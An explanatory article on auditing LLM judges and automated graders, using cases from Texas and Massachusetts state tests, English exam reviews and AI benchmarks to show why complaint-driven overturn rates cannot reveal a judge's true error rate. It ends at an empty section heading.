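# Estimating the error rate of an LLM judge from few and self-selected checks

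## What is being estimated when an LLM judge is audited?

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Organisations increasingly use LLMs to assess other models' answers, students' code and factual claims. An *LLM judge* is a language model, together with its prompt and the code around it, that gives each item a verdict or a grade. People use judges because they can work through thousands of items in an afternoon, but this volume also means that nobody looks at most of the output. Auditing a judge means finding out how often its verdicts are wrong and how much those errors distort any published score based on them.

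*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how a researcher typically comes to use an LLM judge. An invented researcher, Florence, marks 100 model answers by hand on a scale of 1 to 10, finds this too slow, and gives her marking scheme and a few marked examples to a language model. She then runs the model on the same 100 answers and compares its scores with her own. In the simulated data, the model marks systematically lower than she does. Many real users skip this comparison. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines treat the judge's output as the truth or patch it with rules of thumb, such as combining the results of several prompts.

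### From item to published score

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied how well language models explain bugs to beginners, and its pipeline is a useful example. Fourteen models wrote line-by-line comments on each of 366 incorrect Python programs, which high-school students had written for 69 assignments. These comments were the items, and a judge classified every one. The judge's prompt contained the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version, the comments, the test results and a worked example about a program that fails to swap two variables. It instructed the judge to list the student's mistakes and compare the two versions before classifying each comment as "valid" or "invalid", with a short reason. Code then extracted the classifications from the reply and matched them to the comments. Each model's score was the share of its comments that the judge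 classified as valid.

The matching step mattered a good deal. About 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable because the judge's reply left out a comment or garbled a field. When the researchers combined all 14 judges by majority vote, the largest error in any score they could check was 14.8 percentage points. It fell to 4.8 points after they repaired most of the broken replies, without changing any model. The prompt and the code therefore have to count as part of the judge whose error rate is being estimated.

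A *spot check* takes some of the items, obtains a *reference label* for each, and compares it with the judge's verdict. The reference label is the verdict that a careful human procedure gives the same item, though human procedures err too. Jain and colleagues spent about 200 person-hours labelling the entire output of five models, and reused existing labels for a sixth. Few audits have that much time available. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, checked its judge on a core sample of 105 responses from five newer models. These were chosen before the judge had produced any output, so that no verdict could influence the choice. The study labelled another 21 responses when it replaced one of the models with a newer release.

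How items are chosen for checking matters as much as how many are checked. A *random check* is a check of an item drawn by chance with a known probability. A *self-selected check* is a check of a verdict that someone, usually an affected party, chose to look at.

### The four cells

Suppose an organisation lets an LLM judge pass or fail 20,000 items, each with an owner who sees the verdict and may challenge it. The judge passes 14,000 and fails 6,000. Because the case is invented, it can include a reference label for every item, which almost no real auditor has.

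| | Should pass | Should fail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 13,300 | 700 (wrong passes) | 14,000 |
| **Judge fails** | 720 (wrong fails) | 5,280 | 6,000 |
| **All** | 14,020 | 5,980 | 20,000 |

A *wrong pass* is an item that the judge passed and should have failed; a *wrong fail* is the reverse. A real auditor can count only the right-hand column from the judge's log and has to get the rest by checking items.

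Several rates follow from the table, and they are easy to confuse because they share the same few numerators.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate: share of all verdicts that are wrong | 1,420 of 20,000 | 7.1% |
| Sensitivity: share of truly passing items that the judge passes | 13,300 of 14,020 | 94.9% |
| Specificity: share of truly failing items that the judge fails | 5,280 of 5,980 | 88.3% |
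| Share of "pass" verdicts that are wrong | 700 of 14,000 | 5.0% |
| Share of "fail" verdicts that are wrong | 720 of 6,000 | 12.0% |

Machine-learning papers usually write "true positive rate" for sensitivity and "true negative rate" for specificity.

An owner holding a "fail" will care most about the 12%, which depends heavily on the mix of items. If the same judge graded 20,000 items of which 98% deserved to pass, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its error rate would fall to 5.3%. This is because the judge does better on good items, and nearly all the items would be good. But it would issue about 1,360 fails, and about 1,010 of those, or roughly three quarters, would be wrong. The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are stable across mixes. Jain and colleagues, who rely on this kind of stability, call it a strong assumption.

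### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy is 100% minus the error rate. It combines the two kinds of error, and when nearly all items are good, it carries almost no information about how well the judge handles the bad ones.

In the human-labeled part of the Python comment data, experts found 5,520 valid comments and 453 invalid ones. Most of the 14 judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments, and most caught under 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 90.6% of the time, while a program that labeled every comment valid would be right 92.4% of the time. Pooling the judges has limits too, since about a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14.

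Jain and colleagues call the pattern agreeableness bias. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a plain-language summary from their group at AICET, slightly overstates the finding by extending it to all 14 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its accuracy was therefore roughly 81.5%, far below that of a judge that accepts every comment. Someone who wanted to keep bad feedback away from students might still prefer Gemini.

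These were models of 2025 and earlier, and some of their faults have faded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, has almost disappeared from the LLM judges of 2026. The gap between agreement and detection seems to have faded less. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) had three recent models check the answer key of a grammar test, which names the acceptable sentence in each pair. About twenty people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 pairs no more than half of them sided with the key. When asked to pick the better sentence, the models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the 19 bad labels, while a single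 person, who agreed with the majority on only 86.9% of pairs, caught 47%.

Nineteen bad labels is a small sample. On a French set with 112 bad labels, the same models caught 38% to 46% of them, not far below the 50% one person caught, so the size of the gap between the human and the models is quite uncertain. Still, on both sets the single human ranks below all three models by agreement and above them by detection.

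Cohen's kappa is a partial remedy. It discounts the agreement that two markers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label, so the blind stamp scores zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found kappa 33.8 to 41.3 points below raw agreement for the judges it tested on MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions, and recommends correcting for chance by default. That seems right, but kappa can be low when labels are lopsided, even if agreement is high. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, it was low on two measures where the judge and the humans agreed on most responses. Kappa is also a single number, so finding out which kind of error a judge makes still requires the four cells.

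### Wrong verdicts, nearly right score

The organisation with the 20,000 items will probably publish a pass rate. The judge's pass rate is 70.0%, and the true rate is 70.1% (14,020 of 20,000). The judge gave 1,420 wrong verdicts, but its count of passes is only 20 too low because the 700 undeserved passes nearly offset the 720 undeserved fails.

Reducing the judge's error rate can even make the published pass rate less accurate. Suppose a new prompt eliminates all 700 wrong passes and leaves the wrong fails unchanged. The error rate drops from 7.1% to 3.6%, but the published pass rate also drops, to 66.5%, and is now 3.6 points too low.

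How often verdicts are wrong is therefore a different question from how far off the published score is. The pass rate can never be off by more than the error rate, but it can be exactly right even when many verdicts are wrong, because undeserved passes and undeserved fails can cancel out. An accurate pass rate does not help the 720 owners with undeserved fails. A reader who only wants to compare this year's pass rate with last year's may not mind the wrong verdicts if they keep cancelling out, but nothing guarantees that they will.

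In the Python study, wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted comments often did not cancel out. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones would rate 94.4% of the comments as valid when 92.4% are. That is an error of only two points, even though the judge misses three quarters of the invalid comments. Actual judges were sometimes much further off. Human experts found 92.8% of the comments by one model, Qwen Coder Plus, to be valid, while the 14 judges' figures ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Jain and colleagues stress that judges overestimate, and on the whole they did, but the largest single error was the 17.6-point underestimate for Qwen Coder Plus.

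Some users need only a ranking, which can stay accurate even when a judge's errors distort the scores. Tang and Qu deleted every sentence pair that one of their judges had flagged as having a bad label, then tested ten small open models on the remaining pairs. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number of pairs at random changed nothing. The judge had tended to flag pairs that had good labels but were hard for the tested models. Deleting them inflated all ten models' scores but barely changed their ranking.

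### Adding the complaints

The owners in the invented example now look at their verdicts, none of which has been checked yet. They challenge 10% of the wrongly failed items (72 challenges), 2.5% of the rightly failed items (132 challenges), and none of the passes. A human reviewer checks all 204 challenged verdicts and changes 72 of them. The *overturn rate*, the share of challenged verdicts that the reviewer changes, is 35%.

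The judge's true error rate is 7.1%. A critic who treated the challenged verdicts as typical of the rest would conclude that the judge is wrong a third of the time. The organisation could instead divide the 72 errors found among challenged verdicts by all 20,000 verdicts and report an error rate of 0.36%. That calculation counts every unchallenged verdict as correct, although they include 648 wrong fails and all 700 wrong passes.

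Part of the difficulty is that 204 checks is a small sample. If the organisation had drawn 204 of its verdicts at random, it should have expected 14 or 15 wrong ones, but the actual number would have depended on chance. About 95% of such draws would contain between 8 and 22 wrong verdicts, giving an estimated error rate between about 4% and 11%. This chance error is about equally likely to make the estimate too high or too low, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

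Self-selection is a separate problem that a larger sample does not fix. Owners are four times as likely to challenge a wrong fail as a right one; this factor is the *reporting ratio*. Wrong fails therefore make up 35% of challenged fails, though they are only 12% of all fails. Wrong passes are missing altogether, since an owner has no reason to challenge an undeserved pass. The result is bias, an error with a consistent direction. If the judge kept running until it had issued 200,000 verdicts, and owners complained at the same rates, there would be 2,040 challenges and 720 changed verdicts, so the overturn rate would still be 35%.

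One question in Florence's test is the textbook case of survivorship bias. It concerns the Second World War statisticians who had to decide which parts of an aircraft to reinforce. According to Dubois and colleagues, the answer that earns high marks is the parts with no damage, because aircraft hit there often did not return to be examined. Examining more of the returning aircraft would not have added the lost ones to the count. Similarly, the 2,040 challenges would not contain a single wrong pass.

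## What have complaints and re-marks shown about automated grading?

School exams offer some of the best public records of disputed grades, because the authorities often publish how many grades they issued and how many were challenged. Texas and Massachusetts now use computers to score most of the essays in their state tests. In England, people mark the exams, and the regulator publishes figures on challenges every year.

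The American scoring engines are automated graders, but not necessarily LLM judges. *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that Texas officials distinguish their engine from ChatGPT by saying it does not "learn" from one response to the next. That distinction is weak, since an LLM judge with a fixed prompt does not normally learn from one item to the next either. Either way, a machine grades in bulk, and affected people dispute some of the results.

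### How Texas scores and rescores an essay

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the engine that scores written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Developers train the engine on trial answers that people have scored, then test it on answers it has not processed. To qualify, it must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and the distribution of its scores must be similar to theirs.

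In live use, the engine scores every English-language answer first. At least 25% of answers then go to a human scorer, whose score replaces the engine's. Some of these have odd features, such as very few words or unfamiliar vocabulary. Others get low-confidence scores from the engine, often because they fall on the border between two score points.

A district or parent who doubts a score can have a person rescore the answer. The district pays $50 if the score does not improve, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. The agency does not let a rescore lower a score, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), so the Texas record leaves out wrong passes, whichever answers districts send.

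### Requests tripled and corrections doubled

Texas received 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on its reading exams in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 it raised more than 13,300 scores, an overturn rate of about 21%. The 2025 rate was higher. By late July 2025, with reviews still under way, the state had changed nearly 6,200 scores, or 28% of requests. If corrections doubled in 2026, as Menchaca said, the final 2025 count would be nearer 6,650, or 31%.

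As a share of all exams, however, corrections went up. Students took more than 3 million reading tests in 2025, and the state changed about 0.2% of them by midsummer. In 2026 more than 3.2 million students took the exam, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), and the share corrected was about 0.4%. Scoring would seem to have improved by a quarter or more if judged only by the overturn rate, and to have become twice as bad if judged only by the share of exams corrected. Both changes could have happened without any change in scoring, because more people requested rescoring. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to media coverage and to superintendents talking to each other.

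The roughly 43,000 extra requests in 2026 led to about 7,100 extra corrections, or one for every six. We would expect this if districts sent their most doubtful scores first, which they have a financial reason to do. About 3,500 of the tests Dallas submitted in 2025 came back unchanged, which at $50 each comes to roughly $176,000.

A rule change complicates this reading. Since December 2025 the state has automatically rescored the essay of any student whose total is within one point of the next performance level, as the Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts. Those students had been obvious candidates for a paid request. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that one district responded by requesting rescores for students who were two points away instead. The automatic rescores may also have corrected errors that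 a request would otherwise have found, which would lower the overturn rate even if requesters were as selective as before.

Dallas provides a rough test of the two explanations. It sent 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025 and just over 5,100 in 2026, and its overturn rate hardly moved, from 35% to 34%, although the automatic rescores applied there too. In the rest of Texas, requests rose from about 16,200 to about 59,400, and the overturn rate fell from just over a quarter to about a fifth. The growth in requests therefore seems the more likely cause of the fall, though Dallas is only one district and the 2025 state count was incomplete.

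State officials correctly stress that the corrected exams are a small share of the total. But districts asked about only 2% of the 2026 exams, so the 0.4% is not an error rate, just as the 0.36% in the invented example is not.

### The Dallas figures for 2024

The Dallas school district also reported sending more than 4,600 answers for re-marking in 2024, of which roughly 43% gained points. That count does not fit the reported state total of only 2,758 requests on that spring's reading exams.

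Dallas probably counted answers, while the state counted whole tests. *How valid and reliable is this?* (Spurlin, 2025) describes the Dallas material as "answers" from "a sample of STAAR responses". A reading exam contains several written answers, but the state's request form and its $50 charge apply to a whole test. If Dallas submitted two or more answers per test, its 4,600 answers would come from 2,300 tests or fewer, which would fit within the state total. Dallas would then have made most of the requests in Texas that spring, which is possible because Matney says such requests were historically rare. The Dallas figure may also include other subjects or another exam date. The published accounts don't settle the matter, so the two figures should be treated as conflicting for now.

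The 43% overturn rate for 2024 is a share of answers and the 35% rate for 2025 is a share of tests, so the two can't be compared directly. A test counts as raised if any of its answers gains a point, so if Dallas had counted tests in 2024, its figure would probably have been higher than 43% and the fall steeper. Nothing indicates that Dallas chose the 2024 answers at random, although they are described as a "sample".

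### Where the corrections cluster

Overturn rates differed greatly between groups of exams. In 2025 Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for re-marking, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the score rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Across the state, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. In nearby Arlington, the Star-Telegram reported increases for 25% of the tests from grades 3 to 8 that had come back so far, and for 16% of the high-school exams.

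Selection could explain part of this, since third-grade teachers may have picked their cases more carefully or found it easier to tell when a score was wrong. But careful picking does not by itself create a gap of four points out of ten, and it would be odd for teachers in one grade to do so much better than the rest across an entire state. A specific fault in third-grade scoring seems at least as likely, though the Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde's question, "What happened in third grade?", remained open. These complaints cannot be used to estimate what share of all third-grade essays had the wrong score, but they gave the state a good reason to draw a random sample of those essays and find out.

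A group of districts had already sued the state over the engine and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister was not persuaded by the high overturn rates. He wrote that a rescore shows whether the machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". In Alpine, a district of about 900 students, roughly 37% of the 79 tests submitted for rescoring had gained points. An agency official made a similar point to the district's superintendent, attributing the changes to the variability of judging writing and adding that districts typically send only tests with a reasonable likelihood of being adjusted.

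This is a fair reply for one-point gaps, and any audit of a judge needs to answer it. It is much less convincing for the third-grade essays, because two competent readers should rarely differ by four points.

### Machine errors and human errors

Of the 13,300 scores that Texas raised in 2026, the engine had originally given 58% and human scorers 42%. News-Journal reports that computers score about three quarters of written responses. If that was also true in 2026, human scorers gave about a quarter of all scores but over 40% of those later raised, so a human score was roughly twice as likely as a machine score to be raised.

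The overturn rates don't show that people grade worse than the engine, because the state deliberately sends people the borderline and unusual answers, which any grader would score badly. Districts may also have challenged human and machine scores at different rates, so a comparison would require knowing how many of the 64,489 requests concerned each kind of score. Even with those counts, it would compare machine scores on easy answers with human scores on hard ones.

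The state has better evidence on the engine's average performance, because it compared machine and human scores on a random sample. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the engine's scoring met the state's performance criteria on every question across the full sample. The engine did poorly on the low-confidence answers, which the agency takes as a sign that the answers that need human scoring are being sent to human scorers.

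Complaints cannot replace a random check like this one. But the 2023 criteria measure the engine against how often people agree with one another, so it can meet them and still produce many disputed scores. A study of spring 2024 also cannot rule out a new fault in third-grade scoring a year later.

Another Texas figure from 2026 is easy to confuse with the complaint figures. *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit in the state's own annual review, or 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. Content experts had rescored "text entry" questions, where a student types a number, a word or a short phrase. The scoring engine had not graded any of those responses.

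The 1.7% is therefore not evidence for or against the engine. But in this one review, the authority checked every answer of one type without waiting for complaints, and it raised about twice as many scores as all the districts' requests did that year.

### One teacher and 1,400 essays

A single report uncovered a fault in the scoring of Massachusetts's 2025 state tests, known as MCAS, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The state sends preliminary results to districts each summer and gives them a "discrepancy period" to report problems. In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed scores that did not match the essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found two essays whose scores seemed off by one and two points. A third had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

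The state's contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. A temporary technical issue had produced wrong scores on roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%. (The article says this amounts to one or two students in each of 145 affected districts, but 1,400 essays spread over 145 districts is nearly ten each.)

An overturn rate is not very informative here. All three essays in the Lowell report were apparently scored wrongly, which would make the rate 100%, and nearly all the corrections came from the investigation rather than from challenges. The 0.19% is the share of essays mis-scored because of one known fault, so it excludes any ordinary misjudgements the engine made elsewhere.

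People had also scored 10% of the essays to catch discrepancies. We can only infer why this check did not alert anyone to the fault. The sample came to about 75,000 essays. If the state chose them at random, they should have included about 140 of the damaged ones, and the chance of fewer than 100 is tiny. The sample therefore very probably contained many damaged essays.

The fault affected only 140 of 75,000 essays, fewer than two in a thousand, and people and machines often disagree about essays anyway. If they normally differed on 20% of essays, a number invented for illustration, the fault would raise that to about 20.2%, which nobody watching the average would notice. A list of the largest gaps between the two scores might have exposed the fault at once, since a zero beside a six is hard to explain as a difference of taste.

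Alternatively, the human scoring may have been done before the fault began, or the sample may not have been random and may have missed the affected batches.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% of essays might not be enough. But if the errors were missed because the check relied on averages, checking more essays would have made little difference. A 20% check would have included about 280 damaged essays among 150,000, too few to noticeably change the average. The teacher found the problem by looking at individual essays and noticing scores that made no sense.

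### England, where people do the marking

School exams in England provide a record of challenges to grading done without machines. Pupils generally take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, with AS levels as a shorter qualification in between. Schools can ask an exam board to review the marking of a paper. If the reviewer finds an error, the board corrects the mark, and the grade changes if the new total crosses a grade boundary.

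In summer 2025, schools challenged 58,830 AS and A level grades, and the exam boards changed 14,150 of them, or 24.1%, according to the regulator Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). The boards also changed 24.2% of the challenged GCSE grades. The table compares these figures with those for Texas and for the invented organisation with 20,000 verdicts.

| Case | Verdicts issued | Challenged | Changed | Overturn rate | Changed, as a share of all |
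|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas reading exams, 2025 (midsummer count) | over 3 million | about 21,600 | nearly 6,200 | 28% | 0.2% |
| Texas reading exams, 2026 | over 3.2 million | 64,489 | over 13,300 | 21% | 0.4% |
| England, GCSE grades, 2025 | 5,661,970 | 243,150 | 58,725 | 24% | 1.0% |
| England, AS and A level grades, 2025 | 864,810 | 58,830 | 14,150 | 24% | 1.6% |
| Invented example (true error rate 7.1%) | 20,000 | 204 | 72 | 35% | 0.36% |

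The overturn rates don't show which exams a computer graded, since the rates for the human-marked English exams fall between those for the two Texas years. A larger share of all grades changed in England, but schools there also challenged a larger share (4.3% of GCSE grades and 6.8% of AS and A level grades, compared with 2% of exams in Texas in 2026). The rows also define corrections differently, since any added point counts in Texas, while in England the grade has to change.

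### Challenges run in one direction

Unlike Texas, England lets marks fall on review, and they often do. Of the marks that changed, 32.7% fell at AS and A level and 30.3% fell at GCSE, and the rest rose. Grades rarely fell with them. Across both levels, reviewers lowered about 61,600 marks, but only about 250 grades went down. They raised about 137,700 marks, and more than 72,000 grades went up. At AS and A level, about 20 of the 14,150 changed grades went down.

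The most likely reason for this difference is how schools choose which grades to challenge. A school gains most by challenging a mark just below a grade boundary, where one extra mark may raise the grade and losing one would not lower it. Ofqual's figures on which grades schools challenged support this. The most commonly challenged GCSE grade was a 3, which Ofqual connects with the importance of a 4 for further study and jobs. At AS and A level it was a B. This may not fully explain such a lopsided result.

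The marks are therefore better evidence of the underlying errors than the grades are. Even among papers that schools picked in the hope of an increase, nearly a third of the corrections lowered the mark, so markers evidently make plenty of generous mistakes. When such a mistake puts a pupil just above a boundary, neither the pupil nor the school has a reason to ask for a review. The automatic rescoring in Texas misses the same errors, because it gives a second reading to students one point below a performance level but not to those who have only just reached it.

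Dennis Sherwood, a long-standing critic of English grading, calculates in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors* (2025) that 38.8% of reviewed marks changed. He asks how many errors remain in the 97.1% of marks that nobody reviewed.

That is a good question, but the 38.8% cannot answer it, because schools do not pick papers at random.

Ofqual has more direct evidence. As a control, exam boards include answers that senior examiners have already marked in the ordinary markers' work. In research published in 2018, Ofqual used these answers to estimate the probability that a candidate would receive the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have given. It was about 96% in mathematics and about 52% in combined English language and literature. By this standard, close to half of the grades in the latter subject could have been different. In 2025, reviews changed 2.4% of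 AS and A level grades in English literature.

The subjects and years do not match exactly, but that does not explain a gap this large. Part of the gap arises because schools challenged only 11.3% of those English literature grades. The rest is partly due to different definitions of error. As Sherwood explains, a review can change a grade only if it finds a marking error. It cannot change a grade just because a second examiner would have given a somewhat different mark, with neither examiner at fault. The 2018 research counts such differences, which the review system leaves out. An organisation that reports how often its LLM judge is wrong also has to choose what counts as wrong, and the English figures suggest that this choice can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

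### Benchmarks and their developers

When a benchmark grades their models, AI companies are in the same position as the schools. A developer whose model fails a problem has a reason to ask whether the grader was at fault, but much less reason to question a pass.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems graded by software tests rather than an LLM judge. As with an LLM judge, most solutions pass or fail without anyone reading them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which it chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently over 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of the 138. Many of the tests required details that the description never mentioned, and so rejected solutions that worked.

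That percentage is high partly because of how OpenAI chose the problems. A test that rejects working solutions makes a model fail, so looking at failures is an efficient way to find such tests but a poor way to estimate how common they are. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. That is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. It also was not designed to find tests that are too lenient, which would tend to turn up among the problems the model solved.

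In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed AI-written solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests to maintainers from three of the projects involved. Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code. METR estimated that roughly half of the solutions would not have been accepted. The maintainers also rejected some of the original human solutions, which the projects had adopted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this.

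Some of the rejected solutions still deserved to pass by the benchmark's own standard. A maintainer may refuse working code because it is badly written, and the AI systems, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Still, METR deliberately chose solutions that had passed, whose developers had no reason to complain, and so found problems that inspecting failures could not have revealed.

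## What can self-selected checks establish by themselves?

The records of challenges from Texas, Massachusetts and England don't show how much more likely a wrong verdict is to be challenged than a right one. Anyone could use that ratio to calculate the error rate from the overturn rate, but without it the same set of challenges could come from a good judge or a bad one.

### From overturn rate to error rate

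The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the number of wrong verdicts divided by the number of right ones. In the invented example, 720 of the 6,000 fails are wrong, so the odds of error among fails are 720/5,280, or about 0.136. Owners challenged 10% of the wrong fails and 2.5% of the right ones. To get from all fails to challenged fails, we therefore multiply the top of the fraction by 0.10 and the bottom by 0.025, which makes the whole fraction four times as large. That 4 is the reporting ratio, and the same reasoning works for any numbers:

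*odds of error among challenged fails = reporting ratio × odds of error among all fails*

The reviewer changed 72 of the challenged verdicts and upheld 132, which gives odds of 72/132, or about 0.545. Dividing by 4 gives odds of 0.136 again, which correspond to an error rate of 12%.

This works even if some owners challenge every fail and others challenge none, because the calculation uses only the average rates at which owners challenge wrong and right fails. But it assumes that the reviewer decides each challenge correctly.

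A real organisation would know the 72 and the 132 but not the 4. The table shows what it would conclude from different guesses.

| Reporting ratio | Wrong fails | Share of fails that are wrong | Share of wrongly failed owners who complained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,118 | 35.3% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1,286 | 21.4% | 5.6% |
| 4 (the true value) | 720 | 12.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 310 | 5.2% | 23% |
| 20 | 159 | 2.7% | 45% |

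Every row produces exactly 72 successful challenges and 132 unsuccessful ones, so the challenges give no reason to prefer one row to another.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. When the Texas overturn rate fell from 28% to 21%, the odds of a successful request fell by about a third. Either a drop in the reporting ratio from 9 to 6 or a one-third drop in the odds of a scoring error would produce that fall.

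### What 204 challenges are worth

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, derived a more general formula for the error of a non-random sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the gap between a sample's average and the population's average is always the product of three factors:

*error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the items differ. For a yes-or-no property that a share *p* of items have, σ is √(p(1 − p)). The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation across the population between being in the sample and having the property. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. Under random sampling, it is zero on average.

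The gap equals the covariance between being in the sample and having the property, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation between the two times their standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ, and simplifying gives the formula. The derivation uses only algebra, so the formula holds for any sample, provided the recorded values are correct.

Of the 6,000 fails, 204 were challenged, so *f* is 3.4% and the middle factor is about 5.33. With 12% of fails wrong, σ is about 0.325. The 35.3% overturn rate overestimates the error rate among fails by 23.3 percentage points, so ρ must be about 0.13.

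Even a correlation of 0.13, which would count as weak in many fields, makes the estimate much less accurate here. Meng measures this loss with the *effective sample size*, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same average squared error. It is approximately f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which comes to 1.9. The 204 challenges therefore estimate the error rate among fails about as accurately as two random checks would. The typical error from checking two random fails is also about 23 points.

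Meng's example comes from the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was only about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support no better than a random sample of about 400.

We can calculate ρ for the fails only because we invented the example and know the true error rate. Nobody can estimate ρ from the challenges alone, since it depends on how challenged verdicts differ from unchallenged ones. Meng had to use the election results to estimate it. An auditor who could estimate ρ from the challenges could also calculate the error in their estimate of the error rate and subtract it.

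### Why more complaints do not help

If a publicity campaign makes every owner of a fail twice as likely to challenge it, the organisation receives 144 challenges to wrong fails and 264 to right ones, and the overturn rate is still 35.3%. If the campaign continues until the owners of all 720 wrong fails have challenged them, along with a quarter of the other owners, the organisation has 2,040 challenges, covering a third of all fails. The overturn rate is still only about as accurate an estimate of the error rate as two random checks would give. After that, every new challenge is to a right fail, so the overturn rate begins to drop towards 12%.

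This explains why a biased sample may gain most of its accuracy only when it covers nearly the whole population. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) notes that a sample of 99% of a population will be almost exactly right even if the selection was somewhat biased. People often wrongly infer that a biased sample improves steadily as it grows towards 99%.

A drawback of the data defect correlation is that it depends on how many people complain as well as on who complains. When the number of challenges doubles in the example, ρ rises from 0.13 to 0.19, although owners of wrong fails are still exactly four times as likely to complain as the others. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from survey researchers to a critique based on Meng's framework, warns that a rise in the correlation need not mean that the sampling has become more biased, and objects that the framework leaves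 out errors other than sampling bias. For complaints, the reporting ratio seems the better quantity to argue about, since it describes behaviour directly and does not change merely because everyone complains more.

An ordinary confidence interval is misleading here because it allows only for chance. The standard formula for 72 successes in 204 trials gives a 95% interval from 28.7% to 41.9%, but the true error rate among fails is 12%. If the judge issued ten times as many verdicts and owners complained at the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 33.2% and 37.4%, and the true rate would be 22 standard errors from the estimate instead of 7. More data would make the wrong estimate look more certain, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

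The interval can still be used to estimate what share of future challenges will succeed, if the judge and the owners behave as before. This may help the organisation decide how many reviewers to hire.

The same problem has appeared in large surveys whose estimates could later be checked against official figures. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compared a large survey's estimates for the 2024 US presidential election with each state's results. The estimate of Trump's share was within two standard errors of the result in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but off by more than ten standard errors in California and Texas, which had some of the largest samples. The pattern was weaker for Kamala Harris. Two surveys in India overestimated how many adults had received a first Covid-19 vaccine dose, according to *Exploring the big data paradox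 for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023). The survey that typically had 25,000 respondents was further off than the one with 2,700.

Financial auditors have a rule for this situation. *AS 1105*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing American public companies, warns that when evidence is of poor quality, collecting more of the same type cannot make up for it.

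### The range without any assumptions

An auditor who knows nothing about the unchecked verdicts can still calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. In the example, the reviewer has found 72 of the 20,000 verdicts wrong and 132 right. The error rate is 0.36% (72 in 20,000) if the other 19,796 are all right, and 99.3% (19,868 in 20,000) if they are all wrong.

Economists call such limits *Manski bounds*, after Charles Manski. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rate among observed cases and the rate among unobserved cases, and the unobserved rate could be anything from 0% to 100% (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*). The distance between the bounds therefore always equals the unobserved share, which is 99% here.

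Critics could object that a range of 0.36% to 99.3% is useless. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a related method, calculating the largest error that missing survey answers could cause, but by 1977 Cochran thought the results were too large to be useful. Manski replies that when the credible range is wide, researchers should admit it and not adopt assumptions merely to get a precise answer.

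Both have a point. No organisation could act on the range above, but we can see from it that any narrower figure depends almost entirely on assumptions about the unchecked verdicts. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. It therefore makes sense to start with the weakest assumptions and see how much each one narrows the range.

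### Narrowing the range

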